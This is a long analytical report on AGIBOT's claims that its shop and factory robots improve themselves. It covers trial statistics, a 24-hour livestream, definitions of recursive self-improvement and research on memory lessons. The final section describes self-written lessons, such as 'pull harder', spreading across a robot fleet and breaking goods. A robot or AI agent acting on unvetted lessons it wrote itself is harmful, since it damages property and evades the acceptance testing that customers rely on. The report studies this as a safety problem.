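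The fewer the attempts, the more plausible chance is as an explanation for the improvement, as the table shows for four possible totals. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals, which give the true success rates reasonably compatible with each count. The last column gives the p-value from Fisher's two-sided exact test, the probability of a difference at least this unlikely if the true success rate had not changed.

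| Attempts on each of the two days | Range for the first day | Range for the later day | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (2 successes, then 6) | 8–64% | 49–97% | 0.10 |
| 14 (4, then 12) | 12–55% | 60–96% | 0.006 |
| 21 (6, then 18) | 14–50% | 65–95% | 0.0004 |
| 70 (20, then 60) | 19–40% | 76–92% | below 0.000001 |

With seven attempts a day, the ranges overlap and the evidence for any change is weak, but with fourteen, chance is an unlikely explanation. The word "steady" suggests that AGIBOT measured more than one later day. If the robots succeeded in two of seven workflows on the first day and 18 of 21 over three later days, the p-value would be about 0.009.

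But a steady 85.7% would be odd with so few attempts. Even if the true success rate were 6/7, a robot making seven independent attempts a day would score exactly six on only about 40% of days, and on three days in a row only about 6% of the time. Perhaps AGIBOT combined the later days into one figure, or used "steady" loosely.

The seven items may instead have been seven different workflows, each marked as working or not working. Two would have worked on the first day and six by the fifth, while the same one kept failing. That would explain the constant figure, but the p-values above would no longer apply, because they assume repeated attempts with the same chance of success. The result would also show only which workflows the robots could complete, not how reliably they completed them.

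AGIBOT has reported the number of attempts in other cases. In June, AGIBOT (2026) reported that its robots had performed 64,828 tasks during a six-day factory livestream, with a success rate of 99.99%, which implies about six failures. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* states that the evaluation of GO-1 used 30 trials per task. The same figure for the store would settle most of the statistical question.

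### Stored instructions or new weights

The 85.7% store result measures the whole system, including Genie Master and the software that passed orders to the robots, not just GO-3 Preview.

Both of AGIBOT's learning routes, written lessons (Harness RSI) and retrained weights (Policy RSI), could have contributed to the rise. The launch coverage gives a slight reason to think the lessons contributed more. Shanghai Observer credits the rise to G2 robots equipped with Genie Master, then adds that recordings from deployment can "further" improve the policy, which reads as though retraining were an additional step. But a reporter's choice of words is weak evidence, and AGIBOT could have completed one round of retraining before the fifth day.

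In its report on the livestream, 紫牛新闻 credits the two routes together with initial results in the store but doesn't divide the gain between them. It also says the robots practise on their own initiative when the store is quiet late at night. This gives them more experience than customers' orders alone would, but it could complicate the measurement, because the task is easier when nobody is walking between the camera and the shelf. If AGIBOT included practice runs in its success rate, and the robots did more of them as the trial went on, the later days would contain a larger share of easy attempts.

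### The 17.7% gain on harder tasks

According to Shanghai Observer, Ren separately told the same forum that, on some harder tasks, continuing to improve the policy itself after deployment brought a 17.7% gain over supervised fine-tuning alone.

The original Chinese wording is "提升17.7%", or "rose by 17.7%". It doesn't include the usual term for percentage points, 个百分点, so a literal reading makes this a relative gain. Journalists and company speakers often omit the term, however, and the two readings can be far apart:

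| Success with supervised fine-tuning alone | After a relative gain of 17.7% | After a gain of 17.7 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.5% | 37.7% |
| 50% | 58.9% | 67.7% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 97.7% |

The difference between a relative gain and a gain in percentage points is greatest when the starting rate is low, and Ren was talking about difficult tasks. If the robot started at 20%, a relative gain would hardly change its usefulness, while a gain in percentage points would nearly double its successes.

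Average success rose by 16.3 percentage points in the published experiments with Collective Experience Learning, which makes the larger gain believable. But those experiments used a different policy and different tasks, so they don't show what Ren's figure means. The 17.7% may not even refer to success rates, since the sentence doesn't specify the measure. It could refer to a score with partial credit or the number of jobs completed per hour.

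Despite this ambiguity, the comparison improves on the store result by testing continued learning against a named alternative. If both policies received the same tests, a poor first day or an easier set of orders couldn't explain the difference between them. But one policy may have trained on more data. A policy that trains on a thousand additional recordings may do better simply because it has more examples, and AGIBOT might have achieved the same gain with a thousand extra demonstrations.

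Subtracting 17.7 from the store's 57.1-point rise doesn't show how much written lessons contributed, because Shanghai Observer doesn't say the harder tasks were done in the store, and the two figures have different starting points.

### What else could have raised the rate

Engineers may have fixed the system during the five days. 东方财富网's *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026), a Securities Times article carried by the financial portal, quotes Ren as saying that early on, orders failed, the system didn't update their status, and robots got in each other's way. The article doesn't make clear whether this happened during the five-day trial or around the livestream.

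A robot might learn to keep out of another robot's way, but an order status that fails to update usually has to be fixed in the software. If the robots could physically complete 86% of their jobs from the first morning, but two in three orders never reached them correctly, they would finish about 28.6% of all orders. A programmer could repair the connection overnight, and the rate would rise to about 86% even though the robots had learned nothing.

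According to IT之家, AGIBOT said the robots in the store had improved without relying on human demonstrations or debugging. Taken literally, this rules out engineers' fixes as the source of the improvement.

东方财富网 uses narrower wording for the livestream, saying the robots had to manage without human demonstrations or manual debugging *on site*. That would still allow an engineer elsewhere to repair the order system. AGIBOT's statement is therefore good evidence that nobody steered the robots through the difficult movements again, but weaker evidence that nobody changed any software for five days.

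The orders may also have become easier. Suppose the robots complete 90% of fetching orders and 20% of hot-food packing orders every day. If fetching made up 30% of the orders on the first day and 60% on the fifth, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 62% without the robots improving at either task. But to produce the whole rise from 28.6% to 85.7%, fetching would have to go from about 12% of orders to 94%. A change in the mix could therefore have inflated the result, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

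A poor first day is easier to imagine. A newly installed robot may have a badly aligned camera or an inaccurate map of the shelves, and staff may not yet know how much room it needs. They may later hang bags further apart or keep the aisle clear. The later rate would then fairly describe how the store ran, but comparing it with the first-day rate would overstate how much the robots had learned.

The missing results for days two to four would help explain the increase. A small rise each morning would fit a nightly review that adds a few lessons at a time. A single large jump would point to one change, such as a software repair, new weights or an unusually useful lesson. AGIBOT would still have to disclose what it changed that night for readers to know which it was.

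The published studies of robot fleets make it plausible that learning contributed to the 57-point rise. But the store had no comparison robot with learning switched off, so nobody can tell how much of the rise would have happened without learning.

### A trial that could separate the causes

AGIBOT could run two versions of the system in the same store over the same five days. One would learn normally, while the other would keep its first-day weights and an empty memory. Software would randomly assign each order to one version, and the same robots would run both. Both versions would then face the same lighting, customers and mix of jobs, and both would benefit if an engineer repaired the order system or adjusted a gripper.

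The effect of learning would be the difference between the two versions at the end. If the learning version completed 86% of its workflows on the fifth day and the frozen version completed 60%, learning would account for 26 percentage points of the rise, and the rest would have other causes. Staff would have to reset the shelves to a similar condition before each job, because a robot that has learned to hang bags neatly makes the next robot's job easier.

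To separate lessons from retraining, AGIBOT could then test four combinations:

| | First-day weights | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Empty memory | The original system | Retraining alone |
| Lessons from the five days | Written lessons alone | The complete system |

The separate gains from written lessons and retraining might not add up to the total. Suppose the original system succeeds in 30% of jobs, either lessons or retraining alone raises this to 75%, and the complete system reaches 86%. Each method adds 45 points by itself, but together they add only 56 because both solve many of the same problems. There would then be no single correct answer to how much of the rise came from the lessons. AGIBOT would still learn that it could get most of the benefit from lessons without paying for retraining.

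Researchers already test agent software this way. *TARSphere* (2026), a framework for robot agents that do long jobs among simulated people, keeps its language model frozen and tests parts of the surrounding software separately.

The trial would need about 120 attempts with each version, or 480 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 85%. If a job took five minutes, six robots could finish the final tests in under seven hours. Detecting smaller differences, or getting separate results for hot food, fetching and restocking, would take many more attempts.

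AGIBOT should decide on the scoring rule before the trial starts. A sensible rule would set a time limit, report first attempts separately, and count a workflow as a failure if a person has to take over. Reviewers could judge the recordings without knowing which version was controlling the robot. To record human help, AGIBOT could reuse the takeover labels from its public reinforcement-learning dataset, which 紫牛新闻 described in August.

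Ren told Jiemian and other media that, over the next year or two, AGIBOT wants improvements to hold up in independent evaluations without a loss of existing abilities. It also wants robots to need less new data, debugging and engineering when the products, layout or store change. The five-day result does not cover any of these goals. To check for lost abilities, AGIBOT could repeat jobs that the robots already did well on the first day. It could also take the learning and frozen versions to a second store and compare them before either had practised there.

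Outsiders may be able to run part of this trial if AGIBOT goes ahead with the open release that 路 reported. A research group with GO-3 Preview and Genie Master could compare an empty memory with a full one in its own shop. To test retraining, the group would also need the software that turns a shop's recordings into new weights, which the announcement doesn't mention.

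## The 24-hour shift and other working deployments

A livestream that began at 10 a.m. on 2 November showed six G2 robots working in front of customers for a full day. AGIBOT had planned it as the finale to a series of product launches, according to 紫牛新闻's *智元“ AI WAVE”定档10月22日* (2026). 东方财富网's *智元6台精灵G2挑战便利店连续作业24小时，测试机器人自主服务能力* (2026) reported that the robots would use the GO-3 model with Genie Master.

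The store covers less than 100 square metres, and each robot had one main job. 新智元 lists four work periods: a lunch rush from 13:00 to 14:25, an evening rush from 19:00 to 20:00, a night shift from 22:00 to 06:55 without a human store manager, and a breakfast rush from 07:00 to 09:00.

AGIBOT also invited guests to make the work harder. They asked for sugar-free cola that was next to regular cola, mixed up the chewing gum, and blocked the aisle with their bodies and a box. Someone shook a container while a robot was trying to take food from it, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026).

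### 1,730 tasks out of how many?

AGIBOT counted 1,730 completed tasks. The table sets the final totals beside an earlier count from 东方财富网's *智元6台精灵G2便利店在岗4.5小时 累计完成337项任务* (2026).

| Robot's job | Completed by 14:30 | Completed in 24 hours | AGIBOT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 116 | 683 | Passed |
| Fetching and delivering items | 84 | 369 | Passed |
| Making coffee | 30 | 147 | Passed |
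| Breakfast and other hot food | 40 | 126 | Passed |
| Restocking and shelf patrols | 27 | 277 | Failed |
| Clearing tables | 40 | 128 | Failed |
| Total | 337 | 1,730 | Four of six passed |

None of this gives a success rate, because AGIBOT hasn't published the number of attempts. The coffee robot's 147 coffees would mean a 98% success rate if it received 150 orders, but 73.5% if it received 200. AGIBOT should have the data. According to Gasgoo, Ren Guanghui told reporters that the company also tracked response times, human takeovers, recovery times and the share of time the system was available. The published results don't include these measures.

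The total also combines very different kinds of work. In *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*, Łysoń (2026) calculated that greetings and customer service made up 39.5% of it, and that each robot averaged about 12 tasks an hour. The five robots doing other work completed 1,047 tasks, or about nine per robot per hour. Some of those tasks may have involved no handling, since a patrol that finds a full shelf could count as a completed task.

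The counts also can't show whether the robots improved during the day. Restocking and patrols rose from six an hour before 14:30 to about 13 an hour afterwards, while table cleanings fell from about nine an hour to 4.5. The shelf robot may have become faster, but it may also have had more time for patrols when the shop was quiet. With fewer customers, there would also be fewer tables to clean, however well the cleaning robot worked.

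### What went wrong

*第一批打工的人形机器人，有的已经失业了* (潘哥, 2026) describes three mistakes by the cleaning robot. It mistook the grain of a wooden table for a coffee stain and kept wiping it, left the shop to look for another bin when the one inside was full, and nearly threw away food that a customer had put down. 新智元, whose reporters followed the broadcast, wrote that the robot threw away a customer's food. The two accounts may describe the same incident or different ones.

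The accounts also differ on why the robot left. 潘哥 describes a search for a bin, while Gasgoo attributes the incident to poor "positional stability", meaning that the robot drifted off its planned route. A written rule such as "if the bin is full, call a member of staff" could prevent a repeat if the planner sent the robot outside to look for a bin, but not if the robot had lost track of its position. In that case, engineers might need to correct its map or sensors.

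AGIBOT failed the shelf robot for being too slow and too passive. 潘哥 writes that it waited for an instruction when a gap appeared on a shelf. But on the first evening, 紫牛新闻 had reported that the restocking robot noticed gaps and began refilling them without a reminder. The newspaper reported in the same article that the robots could tell a surface pattern from a spill, which the cleaning robot failed to do with the wood grain. Its reporters may have seen the robots when they happened to work well, or repeated a description of how they were supposed to work. Either way, a single successful demonstration is little evidence of how often a robot gets something right.

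The robots that passed also made mistakes. The hot-food robot tore a bun and dropped a corn cob. During a busy mealtime, the coffee robot's orders didn't update in the system. The fetching robot brought Ren a cola but handed it over too roughly.

东方财富网 describes one recovery, in which a robot dropped a sponge cake because it used the wrong force, then adjusted its gripper and tried again. Retrying is useful in a shop, but it doesn't show that the robot will grip the next cake correctly on the first try. To show learning, AGIBOT would have to report fewer dropped cakes over the following shifts.

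AGIBOT does not appear to have reported such a follow-up for the cake or any other mistake. Ren had said that recordings from the livestream would normally contribute to a new version of the policy within one to two weeks. 潘哥's article, published on 18 November, 15 days after the shift ended, described the mistakes but no fixes. AGIBOT may have corrected some of them without announcing it. It could easily have shown progress with a short video of the updated cleaning robot at the same wooden table, with the same full bin nearby.

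The shift was too short to show much learning. Ren says written lessons take effect the next day, so a review during the night could have helped only with the last few hours. Passing didn't require improvement either. 新智元 lists the four criteria as time on the job, number of services, performance across the four work periods and customer approval.

### How much people helped

Technicians put the robot that fetched items on scheduled patrols because it wasn't doing its work. It isn't clear whether they made the change before or during the broadcast.

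The robots may have had human support at night even though no store manager was present. 新智元 reports that technical experts took part as "mentors" but doesn't give their hours. 东方财富网 describes the night work as unattended, but Ren's list of measurements included human takeovers, which suggests that AGIBOT had a way for people to take control. The number of takeovers is unclear.

Charging and maintenance are just as unclear. TechSpot points out that "24 hours of continuous operation" doesn't reveal whether individual robots took breaks. Łysoń notes that there are no independently verified figures for downtime or human intervention. AGIBOT advertises eight hours of battery life for the G2 Max, a heavier robot it launched in October with two swappable batteries. If the ordinary G2 lasts about as long, each robot would have needed fresh batteries or charging at least twice, unless it worked plugged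 in. The four listed work periods cover only 13 hours and 20 minutes, which would leave time for charging or battery swaps, but AGIBOT hasn't published a log.

Viewers would also struggle to recognise remote control, because an operator in another building can move a robot's arms without appearing on camera. China Youth Daily's *有了工牌的机器人，什么时候真正“顶班”* (2026) describes how 灵御智能 (Lingyu) does this openly. Its robots hand out food samples in Beijing supermarkets while operators with virtual-reality headsets take over from a control centre. In some stores, a person operates the robot for 40 minutes, and then it dances on its own for half an hour. Zhou Bozhen, the company's head of marketing, worries that other firms exaggerate their robots' autonomy and that buyers later discover people are operating them.

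This doesn't show that AGIBOT used remote operators in Shanghai. It does show why the company should publish the takeover count, and AGIBOT already has a measure that would require it to record remote control. At the October launch it introduced the *Worken*, a unit of useful robot work, which 齐 defines as follows:

Worken = active robots × autonomous working hours × relative output

The relative output is 1.0 if a robot produces as much acceptable work per hour as a standard human worker. Time under remote control doesn't count. If six robots worked for 24 hours without remote control at half a person's output, the total would be 6 × 24 × 0.5 = 72 Worken. If people controlled them remotely for a quarter of that time, the total would be 54. AGIBOT hasn't published a Worken figure for the livestream.

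### The tablet factory

AGIBOT's longest documented deployment is at a factory in Nanchang where the electronics manufacturer Longcheer makes tablets. The robots load tablets into test equipment and remove them afterwards. 齐 reported in early November that robots there had been running steadily for more than seven months.

Most of the figures come from two broadcasts. In the first, in April, a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026). The second showed robots on a tablet production line from 8:00 to 19:00 each day from 23 to 28 June. Their work included testing the tablets' screens, software, sound and radio emissions (高, *智元精灵G2开启全球首个3C产线质检工段全覆盖真实作业直播*, 2026). Over the six days, the robots performed 64,828 operations while the line produced 17,625 tablets. According to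 齐, their pace was 22.5 seconds per piece, about the same as a human worker's.

These numbers are reasonably consistent. They give 3.7 robot operations per tablet, which makes sense if each tablet went through about four tests. 潘哥 says there were eight robots. At 22.5 seconds per operation, eight robots could perform about 82,000 operations in the 64 hours that AGIBOT reports, and the published total is 79% of that. Waiting for tablets, battery changes or stoppages could account for the remaining time.

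AGIBOT reported a success rate of 99.99%, or about six failures, while 潘哥 gives 99.97%, or about 19. Both are excellent results for a job that a robot repeats thousands of times a day. Unlike the store total, this record allows an estimate of how often the robots failed, although AGIBOT hasn't said whether it counted operations as successful when a person helped.

The factory record is good evidence of reliability but little evidence of learning, because a robot that never changed could have produced it. At a fixed station, similar tablets arrive at roughly the same place and the robot puts them into the same machine, so once engineers have found movements that work, the best policy is to keep repeating them. A robot that already succeeds 99.99% of the time also has almost no room to improve.

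The two broadcasts show no clear improvement over time. If the robots had already had June's failure rate of one in 10,000 in April, they would have had about an 80% chance of completing 2,283 tasks without an error. They didn't get faster either. An April AGIBOT press release carried by the news agency AAP gave 19 to 20 seconds per operation, compared with 22.5 in June. The June robots covered more kinds of test, so the published figures can't be used to tell whether they had improved or become worse.

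As AGIBOT says, a live production line isn't completely predictable. Parts can shift, people walk past, and a delay at one station affects the next. The robots must have coped with some of this to reach 64,828 operations, but good training before installation can prepare robots for small variations. The factory would provide evidence of learning after installation if Longcheer introduced a new tablet, the robots mishandled it at first, and their error rate then fell without engineers changing the system.

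The June broadcast also took place four months before AGIBOT released GO-3 Preview. It supports the company's claim that it can keep robots working in a factory, but it doesn't show what the new model can learn there.

### Ten robots for each support engineer

A learning robot should eventually need less help from engineers, so AGIBOT's move from one robot per support engineer to ten may be better evidence of learning than a count of completed tasks. Six shop robots would have needed six engineers at the original ratio, but would take up 60% of one engineer's time at the current one.

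However, AGIBOT could have reached ten to one without its robots learning anything. More reliable hardware and better remote diagnosis would reduce the work per robot, and so would putting many robots in one place, because engineers would travel less. 齐 reports that AGIBOT has nearly 500 robots at the Chimelong resort in Hengqin, where, according to 潘哥, they mostly play games with visitors or act as guides. A robot that plays rock-paper-scissors probably needs less attention than one that handles hot buns, so a growing share of game and guide jobs could improve the company's average even if shop robots needed as much support as before.

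AGIBOT also hasn't explained which people it counts in the ratio. If ten robots need one engineer on duty at all times, covering the 168 hours in a week takes more than four engineers working 40 hours each. There would then be ten robots for each engineer on duty, but about 2.4 for each engineer employed. Including remote operators and the customer's own staff could also change the ratio.

These costs can decide whether a shop keeps its robots. Łysoń reports that the Chinese retailer Hongqi Chain ended work on a robotic sales system in July 2026 because the system wasn't ready for mass commercial use and further investment made too little economic sense. 东方财富网 describes another failed trial, at an unnamed convenience chain, in which a robot serving customers at night kept dropping glass bottles wet with condensation. Ren told the same reporter that AGIBOT still has to handle rare problems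 and adapt to new shops with little data. To show that learning reduces support costs, AGIBOT could report engineer hours per robot in the first and third months at each new shop, with the type of work kept the same.

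## Whether this counts as robots improving themselves

AGIBOT says its store robots were the first to show Physical RSI (recursive self-improvement) in a real business. The word "recursive" makes this a bigger claim than learning from mistakes.

The most detailed account of the company's case is 网易's *Physical RSI第一站！便利店打工“人”自己进化，物理AI飞轮启动了* (2026), an article by the AI outlet QbitAI. Genie Master is supposed to take over work that engineers used to do. At the hidden shelf hook, it found the cause of the failure, changed the method and kept the lesson without human help. When the store is quiet, it also picks out tasks that keep failing or take too long and has the robots practise them. The software also judges whether the result is good enough.

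Other real robots had already improved without new demonstrations. Chen Youwen's DoNews column *最先跑通具身智能RSI的，未必是模型最强的公司* (2026) describes Q-Planning, a method that raised success on two tasks from 40% to 90% and from 25% to 80% over five rounds. People still reset the scene and judged every attempt. If AGIBOT's software really judged the attempts itself in a working shop, that is an advance on Q-Planning, regardless of what AGIBOT calls it.

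### A competitor's three levels

On 1 November, 星衍智能, the company behind the rival system Auriga, proposed a scale that sorts claims of robot self-improvement by what the improvement changes. 机器之心 published the scale.

| Level | What the system does | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Improving an answer | Resets one task again and again, changing the movements until they work better | A solution to that task |
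| Improving an attempt | Adjusts its movements during a single run, without a reset | Possibly nothing |
| Improving the system | Finds a problem that recurs across tasks and improves a shared tool, control routine or skill | A tool that later tasks can use, with tests on new tasks to show that it helps |

The recovery at the hook belongs on the second level because the robot failed, changed its method and carried on from where it was. If the software had then retained nothing from the episode, the next robot would have missed the same hook.

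Practice in quiet hours is closer to the first level, because the robot repeats a weak task until it improves. Before each new attempt, the robot or a member of staff has to take the bag off the hook again.

The nightly memory is meant to reach the third level. Its lesson "Use the wrist camera first" applies to any small target with a blocked view, and every robot can read it. But according to 网易, Harness RSI leaves the existing tool interfaces unchanged, so it is debatable whether a new written rule counts as an improved tool. A bigger obstacle is that the third level requires tests on new tasks, and AGIBOT hasn't published any for this lesson.

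The retrained policy is more likely to qualify, because the robot uses the same network for all its tasks. But training on recordings of the hook might only make the robot better at hanging products, which would be a first-level result. To rule that out, AGIBOT would have to test the new weights on tasks that weren't in the recordings.

Auriga hasn't reached the third level either. Its makers say they chose to start from general, system-level abilities, but people built those abilities, and Auriga's own recoveries during the tests belong on the second level. The scale comes from a company with a product to sell. It also has no level for recursion, so a robot that improved one shared tool every month would be at the top even if it never got faster at making improvements.

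### Getting better at learning

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, define Physical RSI more strictly. Their paper came out in October, the same month as Genie Master, and its authors work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and 15 other institutions. They describe one round of improvement like this:

(Θ_(k+1), H_(k+1), Φ_(k+1)) = Φ_k(Θ_k, H_k, Φ_k; D_(k+1))

Θ stands for the weights of the robot's models and H for the harness around them, including prompts and memory. D is the store of recorded experience. Φ is the improvement procedure that turns those records into changes, and k counts the rounds.

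In the shop, D contains the recordings of dropped bags. The lesson about the wrist camera changes H, and retraining changes Θ. Φ would be the software that reviews the records, writes the lessons, chooses what to practise and retrains the policy. If Φ stays the same, the robot can get better at hanging bags every week while its method of learning does not improve.

Recursion requires a change in Φ itself. Suppose the nightly review often attributes failures to the grip when the real problem is the camera view. If the software detected this and began to check the images first, it would find the cause of many later failures sooner, including failures that don't involve hooks. Zhou and colleagues also require evidence that the change helped. Given the same starting robot, experience and budget, the new procedure must produce a better robot than the old one, and the gain must extend across tasks.

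AGIBOT has described changes to Θ and H, but not to Φ. The closest to a change in Φ in 网易's account is that the nightly review can rewrite the rules for deciding whether a task is complete. For example, a rule that the bag must still be hanging after the hand withdraws would keep some false successes out of the training data, so the next policy might learn more from the same number of recordings. That could be a small step towards recursion, but AGIBOT hasn't reported that it happened.

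Zhou and colleagues use their own six-level scale. Recovery within a job doesn't raise a system above the lowest level, because the change ends with the job. Systems whose lasting changes depend on human corrections or labels also stay at that level. That would include AGIBOT's published fleet experiments, in which operators corrected the robots or marked each run as a success or failure. The store trial could rank one level higher, as self-improvement on the same task, if nobody edited the system during the five days and the learning software could not alter the scoring. AGIBOT has not documented that either condition was met.

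Their survey of existing research found no system that demonstrates Physical RSI by this definition. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a second survey, found that most of the work it covered achieves self-improvement but that few systems make a recursive update. *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, a 2026 paper on reusable skills for robot agents, calls a gain self-improvement only when it is measured against a control version, which the convenience store did not have.

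### What people in the field say

No independent roboticist appears to have publicly assessed the store trial. The day AGIBOT announced Genie Master, 紫牛新闻 quoted an unnamed industry insider who called it a turning point for the field but said self-improvement still depends on good data and a lot of computing power.

Peng, who interviewed executives at AGIBOT and three other robotics companies, concluded that most of what the industry can show so far is self-improvement, and that the claim that it is recursive needs more evidence. Chen Yingcong, a scientist at one of those companies, 诺因智能, compared self-improvement to going faster and recursive self-improvement to accelerating faster. Another of the companies, 自变量, said the direction is real but the idea of unlimited acceleration is false.

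The column also reports general remarks on RSI by AI researchers, none of them about AGIBOT. Jeff Dean said that recursion has to improve the system that proposes the improvements. Yann LeCun argued that the speed of experiments limits any loop that has to pass through the real world. That limit applies to a shop robot. A better nightly review can help it learn more from 100 attempts at hanging a bag, but the arm still needs time to make those attempts.

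The label is spreading to other robots. 爱范儿's *大晓机器人双脑协同架构首次落地酒店洗衣场景* (2026) describes hotel laundry robots from 大晓机器人 that use "embodied RSI" to keep improving from real-robot feedback. As described, these robots are also learning, but nothing indicates that their learning procedure changes.

### What a recursive result would look like

Suppose AGIBOT put robots into three stores, one after another, and counted how many failures the software needed before it wrote a lesson that worked. The figures below are invented.

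| | First store | Second store | Third store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the first day, learning only | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| Failures per new lesson, learning only | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Failures per new lesson, recursive improvement | 12 | 8 | 5 |

In the learning-only case, robots start in each new store knowing more, so customers see steady improvement. But a problem the memory doesn't cover takes as many failures to solve in the third store as in the first.

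A falling count would be encouraging, but it could have other causes. The third store might have easier problems, or its new problems might resemble old ones, so that the memory already held part of the solution. AGIBOT might also have installed a better language model. To rule these out, it could compare the original review procedure with the latest one in a new store, giving each the same first-day weights, an empty memory and the same number of attempts. If the robots that learned under the latest procedure ended up performing better in several stores, the software would have become better at teaching robots.

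As a more practical measure, Peng suggests the amount of human demonstration, analysis and debugging needed for each verified new skill. A customer would care more about this number than about recursion. But it could fall because engineers had written better tools, so a drop wouldn't show that the robots had improved their own learning.

AGIBOT hasn't published the number of failures per lesson for any store. Outside robotics, the company Weco tested whether better versions of an AI research agent were also better at improving agents. According to Chen Youwen, Weco's system produced seven successive improvements in 100 unattended rounds, but Weco concluded that the results didn't establish that better versions were better at improving agents.

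### A direct test on a simulated arm

The closest robot experiment is in Yang and Xu's *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026). The agent, a language model with fixed weights, controlled a simulated six-jointed arm. As in Harness RSI, only text could change. A second model read records of the agent's failures and wrote rules and facts for it. Rules couldn't contain numbers, and each fact had to cite the measurement it came from. The system kept a new set only if the agent passed at least three more validation runs with it than with the old one and was no less safe.

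The researchers then tested the agent on 11 kinds of task that had not been used in the learning procedure. It completed 42 of 99 runs without lessons, and between 60 and 84 with the lessons from five separate learning processes.

Most of the gain came from using the language model more efficiently. The agent could make only 14 requests to the model per task, and it learned from the lessons to put a whole pick-and-place sequence into one request, though the average task took no less time. Without a limit, it had solved 47 of 51 pilot tasks with no lessons, so the experiment measured how well it worked under a tight request limit.

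Yang and Xu then let the system rewrite the instructions for writing lessons, which is a change to Φ. In the first attempt, all three rewrites did slightly worse than the original. They were full of tips for this particular arm, such as how high to hover, instead of advice on how to learn. The researchers then banned any mention of the robot's tools or body and tried again. This time the system adopted one rewrite. Using its lessons, the robot passed 112 of 144 runs, compared with 83 for the original method. But a nearly identical version of the original method had passed 117 in the first attempt, so the 83 may have been bad luck.

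A further comparison carried out three new learning processes with each method. On one of the two test sets, the agent succeeded in 229 of 297 runs with lessons from the rewritten method, compared with 166 with lessons from the original. All three learning processes that used the rewritten method produced better lessons than the agent started with, while only one of the three that used the original did.

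This apparently large difference has to be judged by the number of learning processes, and there were only six, three on each side. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.10 on the two test sets, and with so few processes even a perfect separation would have given 0.05. The rewritten method also failed a safety criterion that the researchers had fixed in advance. So the best available test gave a promising sign of recursion in simulation but couldn't confirm it.

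### Whether a lesson helps elsewhere

AGIBOT gives an example of transfer between products, from the hidden hook to towels and earphone cables, but no measurements of it. Even a good result would show only a limited kind of transfer, because Zhou and colleagues define a task by the sequence of skills it requires. Hanging a towel takes the same skills as hanging a bag, so they would call it the same task with a different object. Finding a socket under the counter with the wrist camera and then plugging in a cable would be a different task.

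Many published experiments also fall short of this standard. Zhou and colleagues checked the tests of seven systems and found that only two measured improvement across tasks. One was Nvidia's ASPIRE, which built a library of skills from short simulated tasks and then used it on longer ones.

Transfer between robots has better support. AGIBOT's phone-packing policies did well on two robots that weren't used in training, but these were also G2s, so the result covers only robots of the same model. Auriga reports a bigger change of body, from a two-armed table robot to a one-armed mobile robot. Its harness completed 73.2% of 250 runs on the mobile robot in ten unfamiliar simulated kitchens, according to 机器之心. But engineers built that harness, so its success is little evidence that lessons written by a robot would transfer.

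Transfer between shops is only an expectation. 第一财经's *智元发布具身Agent框架 Genie Master* (2026) reports AGIBOT's statement that improvement after deployment would lay a foundation for copying the system to other settings. 紫牛新闻 asks readers to imagine warehouse robots that improve their own picking routes. Neither article reports a result from a second site.

Lessons can also make performance worse. Yang and Xu ran a simpler version of their system that kept every new set of lessons without testing it. After four rounds, the agent completed 24 of 99 runs on unfamiliar tasks, down from 42 with no lessons. In the third round, its results on the practice tasks were still rising, but its score on the unfamiliar ones had halved because the lessons had begun to include details of particular tasks and fixed positions. A shop that measured success only on its usual products could miss the same problem.

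Changing the language model can also undo the benefit. When Yang and Xu gave one model's lessons to another, the second model's score fell from 21 to 13 out of 99. It followed a rule about moving straight down to a calculated height but miscalculated the height, and the arm did not carry out 108 moves that would have hit the table. AGIBOT may have to retest the stored lessons if it replaces the model inside Genie Master.

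## Keeping a robot safe when its behaviour changes after delivery

AGIBOT's robots have to meet agreed targets for pace, quality and stability before a customer accepts them. Wang Kuan, who is responsible for deployment solutions in AGIBOT's Genie division, described this test at the October launch, according to Shanghai Observer. The result applies to the robot as it was on the day of the test. If the robot later receives a new lesson or AGIBOT installs retrained weights, the arm may move differently in the same situation, and nobody may have tested the new movement.

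A shop robot with a nightly review and a policy update every two weeks might run about 30 combinations of memory and weights in a month. In its report on Genie Master, 紫牛新闻 describes safe trial and error as a problem the industry still has to work on.

### A wrong lesson on every robot

Suppose a robot can't get a bag of crisps off a tight hook, pulls harder and succeeds. That night Harness RSI, the written-lesson route, stores the rule "if a product doesn't come loose, pull harder". The next morning another robot finds a glass bottle wedged in the cooler, follows the rule and brings down the bottle next to it. Because the robots share a memory, every connected robot could make this mistake on the same day, instead of just one.

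Most measurements of this problem come from software agents rather than robots. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) gave a language model 30 tasks in a simulated world of everyday apps. It completed 23% with no stored lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with wrong ones. Wrong lessons were therefore only slightly worse than none, by about one task. But a robot's failed attempt can do more damage than a failed attempt in an app, for example by breaking a bottle.

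The paper also explains how an error can survive deletion. A rule shapes what the agent does, the agent's actions go into its records, and a later review may derive the same rule from those records. For example, if staff deleted the rule "pull harder", a review could derive it again from recordings of robots pulling hard. The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence that wrong lessons do harm. Lessons descended from suspect ones were more often suspect themselves, but the difficulty of the tasks could explain why both were suspect.

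The researchers' remedy is to store only the recordings, write a new lesson for each task and discard it afterwards. They tested this over ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, followed by tasks the agents hadn't practised. On household tasks described in text, the model Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its lessons and 26.7% when it kept them. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, which was much better at these tasks to begin with, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

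Screening lessons before storage also helped, but less than discarding them. On shopping tasks, a check by GPT-5.5 raised success from 38.7% to 46.0%, while the version that discarded its lessons reached 56.0%. However, writing a new lesson for each job could delay a shop robot's start, and the manager would no longer have a list of rules to inspect.

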